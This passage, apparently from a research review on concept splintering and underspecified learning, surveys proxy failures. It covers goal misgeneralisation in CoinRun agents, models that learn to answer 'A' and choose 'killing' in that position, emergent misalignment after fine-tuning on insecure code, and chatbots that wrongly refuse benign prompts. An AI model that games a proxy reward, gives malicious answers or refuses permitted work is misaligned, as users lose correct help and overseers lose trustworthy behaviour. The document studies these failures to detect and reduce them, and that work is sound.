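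D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. People inherit many gene variants together so often that researchers usually pick one to represent each cluster. The team built 1,000 formulas that predict eye pressure from different choices of variant. All worked about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their accuracy varied much more on people the team classed as non-British, and a formula's accuracy on the first group barely predicted its accuracy on the second (a correlation of 0.135).

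They distinguish this from *structural* failure, in which a system can get the best training score only by using the wrong feature. For example, one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew and the picture didn't show, so ignoring it would have made the training score worse. In an underspecified problem, a system can get the same training score using either the right feature or the wrong one.

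### Complete and incomplete correlation

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures how closely a misleading rule follows the right one by the share of cases in which they agree. At 1 the two rules are completely correlated, and at 0.5 the misleading rule is no better than chance. For A and B the share is 1 in training and 0.5 in deployment.

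If the correlation is incomplete, the exceptions can show which feature the labels follow. Suppose that ten of 1,000 training objects had been blue cubes or red eggs, with labels that followed colour. Sorting by colour would then be right every time, and sorting by shape only 990 times. A learner can still fail to use this evidence. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a well-known example in which most training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, and a few show the reverse. A machine can reach a perfect training score by sorting most pictures by background and memorising the exceptions, but it will then misclassify new pictures of cows on beaches.

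When features are completely correlated in the training data, a model has no exceptions to learn from. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) connects this case to model splintering and calls the correct generalisation "fundamentally underspecified". It points out that most work on misleading correlations relies on labelled exceptions, for example by giving them extra weight.

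An enormous number of rules can fit the same training data. If only perfectly typical bleggs and rubes appear in training, 126 of the 128 combinations of their seven features never occur. Each of those could get either label, so 2¹²⁶ different rules, or about 85 trillion trillion trillion, fit the training data perfectly.

### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do in deployment. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is

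deployment error ≤ training error + ½d + λ

The *divergence*, d, measures how far the two distributions differ in ways that matter to the learner. Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. The *best joint error*, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single available rule achieves.

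Suppose again that the machine learned B and the factory meant A. The training error is 0. A and B never disagree in training but disagree on half the objects in deployment, and no other pair of rules based on these two features has a larger gap, so ½d is 0.5. Sorting by A would be right every time in both settings, so λ is 0. The limit is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which equals the machine's actual error.

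Now suppose the factory meant B. The machine then makes no mistakes, but all three terms have the same values as before and the limit is still 0.5. An engineer who knew all three values exactly could not tell from them whether the machine was perfect or useless.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without deployment labels by training a classifier to tell training objects from deployment objects. The best classifier here labels every blue cube and red egg "deployment", which correctly identifies half the deployment objects and misclassifies no training objects. Engineers can therefore learn from unlabelled data that A and B have separated and how often they differ. They can't learn which feature the concept should follow, because the objects on the belt would be the same whichever feature was correct.

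Engineers generally can't estimate λ without deployment labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes an unnecessary term from the older limits, but λ remains and is unavoidable in the worst case.

This makes it risky to train a system to use only features that look the same before and after the shift, which is a popular remedy. If the machine discards A and keeps B, the divergence falls to 0, because half the objects are eggs in both settings. But if the factory meant A, every rule based on B alone is wrong on half the deployment objects, so λ rises to 0.5. The total is the same as before, but all the risk is now in λ, which engineers can't measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that making the two distributions look similar cannot create labels where the training data had no information.

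Assuming a pure covariate shift doesn't help much either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that even under this assumption, learning can fail if the unlabelled data look different in training and deployment, or if no available rule does well in both. The factory has a pure covariate shift and a rule that does well in both settings, but its machine can still be wrong half the time.

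These theorems also assume that every new case has a right label. Ben-David and colleagues do allow fractional labels, so a statistician could give a brain-dead patient a label of 0.5 if doctors were evenly split. If every blue cube and red egg is labeled 0.5, all the rules that fit the training data have the same deployment error, 0.25. Fractional labels are a reasonable way to represent indeterminacy, but they treat a disagreement about what a word should mean as noise, and they can't help anyone resolve it.

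### Hedging and refusing

A designer who doesn't know which feature matters can still limit the error rate. Any answer about a blue cube or a red egg is right on one reading and wrong on the other. These objects make up half the belt, so a rule's error rates on the two readings add up to 50%, and no rule can guarantee an error rate below 25%. A machine can guarantee 25% by calling an object a blegg only if it is both blue and egg-shaped.

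Stavropoulos's new benchmark gives the same result without deployment labels. For each candidate rule, it measures how often the candidate and the chosen rule disagree in deployment, then subtracts the candidate's training error. The chosen rule's score is the largest of these differences. With A and B as the candidates, either feature alone scores 0.5 and the combined rule scores 0.25. A combined rule is even more attractive when one mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a doctor who declares death only when both the heart and the brain have permanently stopped will never declare someone dead who is alive by either standard.

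The other cautious option is to refuse. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the framework that Stavropoulos works in, a learner must either return a rule with a guarantee or reject the new data. If the factory tolerates errors on at most 10% of objects, the learner has to reject these data, because no rule can guarantee an error rate below 25%. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a learner which often rejects new batches can be turned into a test that does slightly better than chance on single cases. The factory could use a much better test, with a machine sorting the blue eggs and red cubes without error and sending everything else to a person.

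### Training in several environments

A learner needs an extra assumption to do better than hedging. One such assumption is that the right feature predicts the label equally well in every environment, while the accuracy of misleading features varies. Suppose colour matches the label in 80% of cases at each of two factories, while shape matches it in 95% at one and 85% at the other. Pooling the data favours shape, which is right 90% of the time on average. *Invariant risk minimization*, a method from 2019, instead looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment, so it favours colour. At a third factory where shape is no better than chance, colour would still be right 80% of the time.

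The method needs the misleading correlation to vary across environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that the method has no effect with only one environment. Adding more factories does not help if A and B agree at all of them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the misleading features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. They also found that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. In one of their settings, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of samples needed. Even with enough data, finding the right features may take an impractical amount of computation, though this last result rests on an unproven assumption about which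 problems are hard.

More encouragingly, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) proved in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that, for any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense, a limited number of randomly chosen environments is enough to find a rule that works in nearly all the others. They assume that some rule does reasonably well in every environment, and that new environments come from the same source as the old ones. Splintering often violates the second assumption. For example, a sample of a thousand hospitals in 1900 would not have included any patients like the ones Mollaret and Goulon described.

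Lopez-Paz takes the idea of invariance further, arguing that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds across relevant changes in the environment, not by how probable it is. The difficulty is deciding which changes are relevant. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that choosing which changes leave a problem essentially the same is equivalent to choosing its essential features. Physicists can use experiments to guide that choice. But the four camps disagree about whether putting a body on a ventilator leaves the question of death essentially the same.

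### Knowing where the labels came from

Causal knowledge from outside the training data can also decide between explanations that fit the data equally well. Epidemiologists can study patients to measure D, how long they stay infectious, and then work out β from the early case counts. At the factory, if we knew that the person who labelled the training objects had sorted them by touch in the dark, we could conclude that the labels followed shape, because colour could not have influenced them.

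That settles what the labels recorded, but the factory may have wanted something else, such as vanadium. It also doesn't help if the labeller looked at both features and never had to choose between them. Doctors after Bichat had this problem, because knowing why the heart and the brain stopped together didn't tell them which one should define death.

### Preferring the simpler rule

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that a learner that penalises complexity will find the right rule, given enough data, if that rule is simpler by a fixed margin than every other rule that fits. If some rivals are almost as simple, the result instead requires that rules of similar simplicity make similar predictions. A and B meet neither condition, because they are equally simple and disagree about half the objects.

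The experiment that motivated this theory was also easier than the factory's problem. An image generator learned from pictures of circles that varied in background, colour and size, and then correctly drew combinations it had never seen. But the training pictures showed each attribute changing while the other two stayed the same, so no two attributes were completely correlated.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong feature. Franklin and colleagues imagine a training set with pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, where telling white from green is simpler than telling the animals apart.

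### Asking about the new combinations

When people know which rule they want, they can identify it with a few new labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data alone. If the only candidates are A and B, one label on a red egg decides between them. If the candidates are the seven blegg features, labels on three well-chosen objects are enough, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to eight possibilities. Some methods look for such objects by training several rules to disagree on unlabelled data.

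Three test objects are enough only if the concept follows a single feature, and a cluster concept does not. Suppose that "blegg" really means having at least four of the seven blegg features. The most natural choice of three test objects gives each of them exactly four blegg features, with one feature present in all three. People would call all three objects bleggs, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the shared feature alone defines a blegg. If any rule that fits the training data could be the right one, somebody would have to label all 126 combinations missing from that data.

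New labels also require people who can supply them, and Mollaret and Goulon could not have labeled their patients no matter how many more they had examined.

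## What trained networks do when correlated features separate

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a trained network still gives some answer on a new case where the rules disagree. That answer depends on how engineers built and trained the network, and it can be found by experiment. The usual method is to train a network on a dataset in which two features always agree, then test it on cases where they don't.

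### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" were completely correlated. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

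Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which can do more damage than incompetence. This is a clear proxy failure, since nobody doubted that the coin was the point of the game.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so a success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They thought the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

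The two parts of the agent in the original experiment learned different wrong rules that both fitted the training levels. The *actor*, which chose the moves, learned to go right. The *critic*, which estimated how much reward was coming, learned to expect reward at the end wall instead of at the coin, which the designers had meant as the goal. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

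Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers at DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. There seems to be no general rule for how many exceptions to the correlation are enough.

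The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with the ratio reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same pattern in newer versions of the cheese and key games, where agents that scored badly on the intended goal still scored well on the proxy.

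It can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. On a simple grid, the test gave paths to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers have to judge CoinRun agents by watching them.

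### Which feature a network picks up

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard image networks to separate two classes of paired pictures. Every image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. After training, they shuffled the digits and the vehicles in turn. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the networks could tell them apart 95.4% of the time when it had no digits to go on.

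The networks had picked the simpler feature. In other tests, Shah and colleagues counted a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the two classes. They gave a network one simple feature and 249 equally predictive but more complex ones, and it used only the simple one.

They then made the simple feature match the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always matched it. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98% or higher on the training examples, probably because they had memorised many of the exceptions. So a few exceptions will not always correct a network, even though they did in CoinRun.

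The networks were just as confident when the digit and the vehicle disagreed as when they matched, so an engineer who monitored only for a drop in confidence would not have noticed that the features had separated.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared more features at once. In the first dataset, the colour, size, shape and orientation of a simple figure all matched its label. When the features later stopped matching one another, all three kinds of network tested followed colour almost perfectly. One kind also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. For photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, though no single feature dominated as colour had. These orders stayed much the same across ten random starting points. When the team left out the top feature, the networks relied most on the next one.

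They argue that a rule about colour takes less information to describe than a rule about shape, so many more settings of a network's weights produce the colour rule, and training is more likely to end at one of them. The result for faces shows how this could hurt people. If age and ethnicity happened to be correlated in the training photographs, a network meant to judge age could end up sorting people by skin colour.

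Armstrong's definition of splintering depends on a notion of simplicity that he does not specify. Training builds a particular notion into a network, and the engineers may not know which one until they test the network.

### How the amount of data matters

More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the cost of a rule is

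L + N × D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts poorly. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The colour rule uses fewer bits in total until N reaches 3,000, after which the shape rule uses fewer.

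If colour and shape are completely correlated, D is zero for both rules. The colour rule then takes 100 bits and the shape rule 1,000, however many examples there are. On this theory, more data of the same kind will never make a network switch away from the simpler feature.

More data can even lead a network to rely on a worse feature. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, and added misleading colours and tiny watermarks to the images. In their theory, networks trained on a small dataset use colour, those trained on a larger one use the digit's shape, and those trained on an even larger one use the watermarks, which are hard to memorise and useful only in training. They report that real networks changed features in the predicted order.

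The unreliable simple feature in Shah and colleagues' experiment is harder to fit into this account. The networks had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly once the simple one was removed, but they kept relying on the simple one while it was present. Perhaps they needed many more examples before the gain in accuracy outweighed the added complexity, or ordinary training can get stuck on a simple rule even after a more complex one becomes the better choice.

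### Two digits and hundreds of features

All these experiments depend on someone being able to list the features in advance. Armstrong gave an example on the AXRP podcast that makes this look doubtful. A network learns from images of one digit above another, where two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any of hundreds of small pieces, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, would also be enough to identify the label.

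Which of these features matter depends on which ones later stop being correlated. For images of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, and for digits whose left and right halves don't match, it is between left and right. Armstrong concluded that choosing just two features was a human judgement.

Scimeca and colleagues ran into this problem with images of faces. Ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for the networks' perfect scores on images where all three matched the label. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably also using another feature, but it had not been labelled and they could not identify it.

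### The right answer is always A

Language models fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten small models on 1,266 school maths problems with four options each. In one version they shuffled the options, and in the other the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were accurate in both versions, but in the second, "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward, much as "get the coin" and "go right" had in CoinRun.

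The test used 135 new problems with the options shuffled. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a Chinese model with 1.5 billion parameters, got about 67% right. After training on problems where the correct answer was always option A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Many of the models could still do the maths. For example, when asked how much more one carton of juice cost than another, one model correctly worked out in writing that the difference was $2, which was option D, but gave A as its final answer. The table shows how often another language model judged that a model's working supported the right answer but its chosen option was wrong.

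| Model and size in billions of parameters | After training with shuffled options | After training with the answer always at A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 2% | 29% |

A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the working with the correct answer, gave lower figures, such as 19% instead of 66% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Both measures rose sharply for the same middle-sized Qwen models. The smallest models could hardly solve the problems, so there was little correct working for the final answer to contradict.

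The habit of choosing A also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the answer at A chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after ordinary training. When Mishra and colleagues asked the model whether it would earn money by killing people or through honest work, it chose killing 84% of the time if that was option A and never if it was option B. This was one question asked 50 times, so it is weak evidence about the model's values, but it does show that the model was choosing by position. After further training with shuffled options, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

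### Narrow training with broad effects

The two readings of the training data can also differ in how broadly they apply. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, or *fine-tuning*, on thousands of coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit every training example, but only the second applies to questions about other subjects. In a control experiment, the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have generalized from the apparent malice in the original examples rather than from the faulty code itself.

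They named the effect *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common it is. After reproducing it in GPT-4o, they trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences. Given an opening about a friend's betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once.

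Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the narrow skill first. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before any broader change appeared, which is why they call the effect a result of overtraining. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), however, describes a regular relationship between how strongly a model learns a behaviour in one domain and how much of it appears in others. In its experiments, changing the training settings couldn't generally reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned. The results may differ because the two papers studied different kinds of behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the narrow and broad changes were harder to separate when they trained models on bad medical advice, which is closer to general dishonesty than faulty code is.

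A model's earlier training probably determines much of the behavior that narrow fine-tuning data don't specify. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), models first learned from documents that gave several traits to the same character. Fine-tuning them on one of these traits later brought out another that they had hardly shown before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

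This resembles how Yudkowsky's factory worker glimpses a patch of blue and expects fur and vanadium. The model has learned from a lot of text that certain traits go together, so training it on one trait brings in the others. The danger here is that the traits stay together when the engineers wanted only one of them.

The effects can be very hard to foresee. Fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds can make it answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that produced 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with effects of this kind. Leading AI models predicted each dataset's effects better than people did. Because the search kept only surprising datasets, the total doesn't show how often ordinary training data have such effects.

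### Shortcuts in working chatbots

Commercial models have similar faults that nobody planted. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. GPT-5.1 answered a list of suggestions such as "if it's sunny, go for a walk" with computer code, apparently because of the repeated "if".

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects these examples and attributes them to the way companies assemble training data. One batch teaches a model to write code, another to refuse dangerous requests, another to correct false claims. Each batch shows the right behaviour for its own examples but rarely shows when that behaviour would be wrong. If the coding examples all share some quirk of wording, the model can learn to treat that quirk as a signal to write code.

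Their search tool combines features of prompts at random, keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses, and repeats. For several models, 100% of the final prompts produced inappropriate refusals, but that figure measures how well the search worked rather than how often ordinary users meet the problem. The faults were fairly stable. When the team reworded the prompts and asked each version 100 times, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the responses. In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data, Murray and colleagues traced many of the faults to particular patterns in that data.

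### Do larger models choose the intended reading?

Larger image models seem to recognize objects more the way people do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went by shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network at the time did so about 22% of the time. By 2023 Google's ViT-22B, roughly a thousand times larger, had reached 87%. It had also learned from far more images, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

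The evidence on whether larger language models fail less is mixed. In the experiment with the answer always at A, the two largest Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. But the largest Llama model, which was bigger than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 82% correct to 31%. Mishra and colleagues concluded that size alone doesn't determine which models fail. Murray and colleagues' search found wrongful refusals in 1% of its final prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. For unnecessary code, the rates were 32% for Opus and 28% for Haiku.

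Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect. The only open models that showed it consistently had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models it covers, including GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

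One plausible explanation is that a larger model starts its training with more abilities and more learned associations. Size tends to help when the intended reading is to solve a problem that the model can already solve, but when the unintended reading is a broad association between traits, a larger model may have learned that association more thoroughly. Nobody has tested this directly, and nearly all the models in the controlled experiments are much less capable than the best ones now in use.

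### The program that found chest drains

The primer's example of the collapsed-lung program comes from *Hidden Stratification* (2020), an audit by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The network had learned from a large public collection of chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a drain that doctors had already put in. Each score in the table is the chance that the network ranks an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without. Guessing would score 0.5.

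| Patients with a collapsed lung | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall score hid the weakness because so many test patients had drains. Any hospital that used the program to find untreated patients would get a score closer to the lowest one. Franklin and colleagues say the drains made the classification "useless", which is too strong, since 0.77 is well above guessing.

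They also claim slightly more than the audit proves when they describe the program as a drain detector. Patients with drains may have had collapses that were easier to see, in which case even a network that ignored the drains would do better on them. Shah and colleagues could rule out this kind of explanation by shuffling the vehicles and leaving the digits alone, but an auditor can't move drains from one patient to another. Even so, a drain is a distinct object that was present in most of the positive examples and few of the others, and networks pick up that kind of feature in experiments.

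### Do all models degrade in use?

The primer's claim that all machine learning models degrade in use is close to what the largest study found. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data without retraining. Quality fell over time in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. Different kinds of model could also degrade very differently on the same data.

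Whether a model has degraded can depend on the measure. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) tracked how well models predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. These overestimates would have made little difference to a doctor deciding whom to see first, but would have led a doctor who treated everyone above a fixed level of risk to treat too many people.

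Not every change in the cases makes a model less accurate. In 2024 Ali Kore and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and after Covid-19 appeared. Their monitoring methods could detect that the images had changed, but the accuracy of the model reading them hardly changed. They recommended monitoring both, because a change in one doesn't reliably indicate a change in the other. Medical AI still has no standard way to do this, and in September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how companies and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

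So "all" is wrong, but most models that nobody retrains probably do lose some quality within a few years.

### What causes the losses

Accuracy can fall without a concept splintering. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The new photographs showed the same kinds of objects as the originals, but every model the team tested did worse on them, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The next year Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the new photographs.

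Two hospital cases come closer to splintering. Bret Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied models that used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die. The hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008, and one model's score fell by 0.29, on the same scale as the chest-drain figures. The patients hadn't changed nearly enough to explain the fall, but the new software recorded the same measurements under different names. When the researchers grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that every code for heart rate counted as heart rate, the score fell by only 0.06. Because repairing the features removed most of the loss, this is unusually good evidence that the change in features caused most of it.

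The other case was a sepsis alarm that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually bacterial, and fever had been one of its warning signs. According to Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021), Covid-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alarm went off for too many patients who didn't have it. Doctors could still say what sepsis was, but the alarm had relied on a sign that now had another common cause.

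Field cases as clear as these are rare. A hospital's patients, equipment, staff and treatments all change at once, and the hospital can't rerun a year with only one of those changes. Experiments can isolate one change, but they rely on correlations that people are unlikely to meet. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that few real exams put every right answer at A. The evidence is most convincing when an audit finds a loss and experiments show that networks tend to pick up the suspected feature.

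Nearly all of this evidence concerns proxy failure. Researchers can only count errors if they know the right answer, so they choose questions that have one. Even when doctors disagree about an X-ray, the dataset usually records only one label.

One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is an exception. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. Nobody had decided whether the goal was yellow things or lines, so neither choice was a mistake. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, which looked like the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues had found. But when Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version, they found that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a single colour channel of the image, and that which channel they used was arbitrary.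 Two agents whose training differed only in the random numbers at the start could make opposite choices.

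## Tests of methods for extending a concept

Networks usually learn one rule, but several research teams have tried to make them find more. The teams first train a system to produce multiple rules that fit the labelled data equally well but disagree about new, unlabelled cases. They then use a little extra information to choose among the rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training pictures that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A label on a single picture of a cow in a desert then shows whether to classify by the animal or the background.

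### Three ways to reward disagreement

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, or *heads*, which answer separately. Every head has to get the labelled cases right. On the unlabelled cases, training penalises each pair of heads for the *mutual information* between their answers, meaning how much one answer reveals about the other. Suppose two heads sort the objects on Yudkowsky's conveyor belt and each calls half the new ones bleggs. The penalty is one bit if they always agree and zero if their answers are independent, in which case they disagree about half the objects. The penalty is also one bit if they always disagree, because a head that reverses the other's answers is using the same feature.

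Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, instead reward as much disagreement as possible. Their method, D-BAT, trains one network in the ordinary way and then a second, which must also fit the labelled data. For each new object, the second network pays a penalty of

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "blegg". If both say 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 0.1, it is only 0.20. The reasoning is pessimistic: nobody knows the right rule for the new cases, so the second network should differ from the first as much as the labelled data allow.

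Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, has a patent pending on a third method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Daniels and colleagues, whose work the company partly funded, describe it using the *mix rate*, the share of new cases on which the candidate rules disagree. If blue cubes and red eggs make up 10% of the objects on the belt, the mix rate for "sort by colour" and "sort by shape" is 10%.

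DivDis works best at a mix rate of 50%, at least when each rule splits the cases evenly, and D-BAT works best at 100%. At a mix rate of 10%, DivDis gives the correct pair of rules a penalty of 0.53 bits, and D-BAT penalises that pair for every ordinary blegg and rube. Both methods therefore push the networks towards some other pair.

ACE needs only a minimum mix rate. It finds the new cases on which its classifiers already come closest to disagreeing, and trains them to disagree about those cases more confidently. For two classifiers, leaving out some adjustable weights, the loss that training tries to reduce is

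L = L_old + mean over S₀₁ of [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] + mean over S₁₀ of [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)]

L_old is the usual penalty for mistakes on the labelled data, summed over both classifiers. S₀₁ contains the objects with the highest values of (1 − p₁)p₂, which are those most likely to be a rube according to the first classifier and a blegg according to the second. S₁₀ contains the objects most likely to get the opposite pair of answers. With 1,000 new objects and a minimum of 50%, each set has 250 members.

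Suppose an object in S₀₁ has p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.7. It adds 0.87 to the average for that set. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the object adds only 0.21. Objects outside both sets add nothing, so the classifiers can still agree about ordinary bleggs.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss as long as neither set is larger than the real number of such objects. This guarantee is modest because wrong pairs may get the same loss, and ordinary training, which ignores the new objects, has the same guarantee. ACE also relies on human concepts corresponding to separate clumps of cases, as Yudkowsky pictured them. Confident answers push the boundary between categories into regions with few cases, which helps less if the cases form a continuum.

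### What the tests found

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets in which two features were completely correlated. The three simpler datasets were a grid of points and two sets of paired pictures, one combining handwritten digits with vehicles. The other three paired birds with backgrounds, hair colour with gender, and negative words such as "not" with contradictions between sentences. The researchers varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 10% to 100% and measured how well the two classifiers recovered both features.

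| Method | Most successful at | Less successful at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACE, minimum of 10% | A mix rate of 10%, where it beat the others | Higher mix rates |
| ACE, minimum of 50% | Mix rates of 50% and above, where it beat the others | Mix rates below 50% |
| DivDis | A mix rate of 50% | Mix rates further from 50% in either direction |
| D-BAT | A mix rate of 100% | Lower mix rates, and features that are about equally simple |

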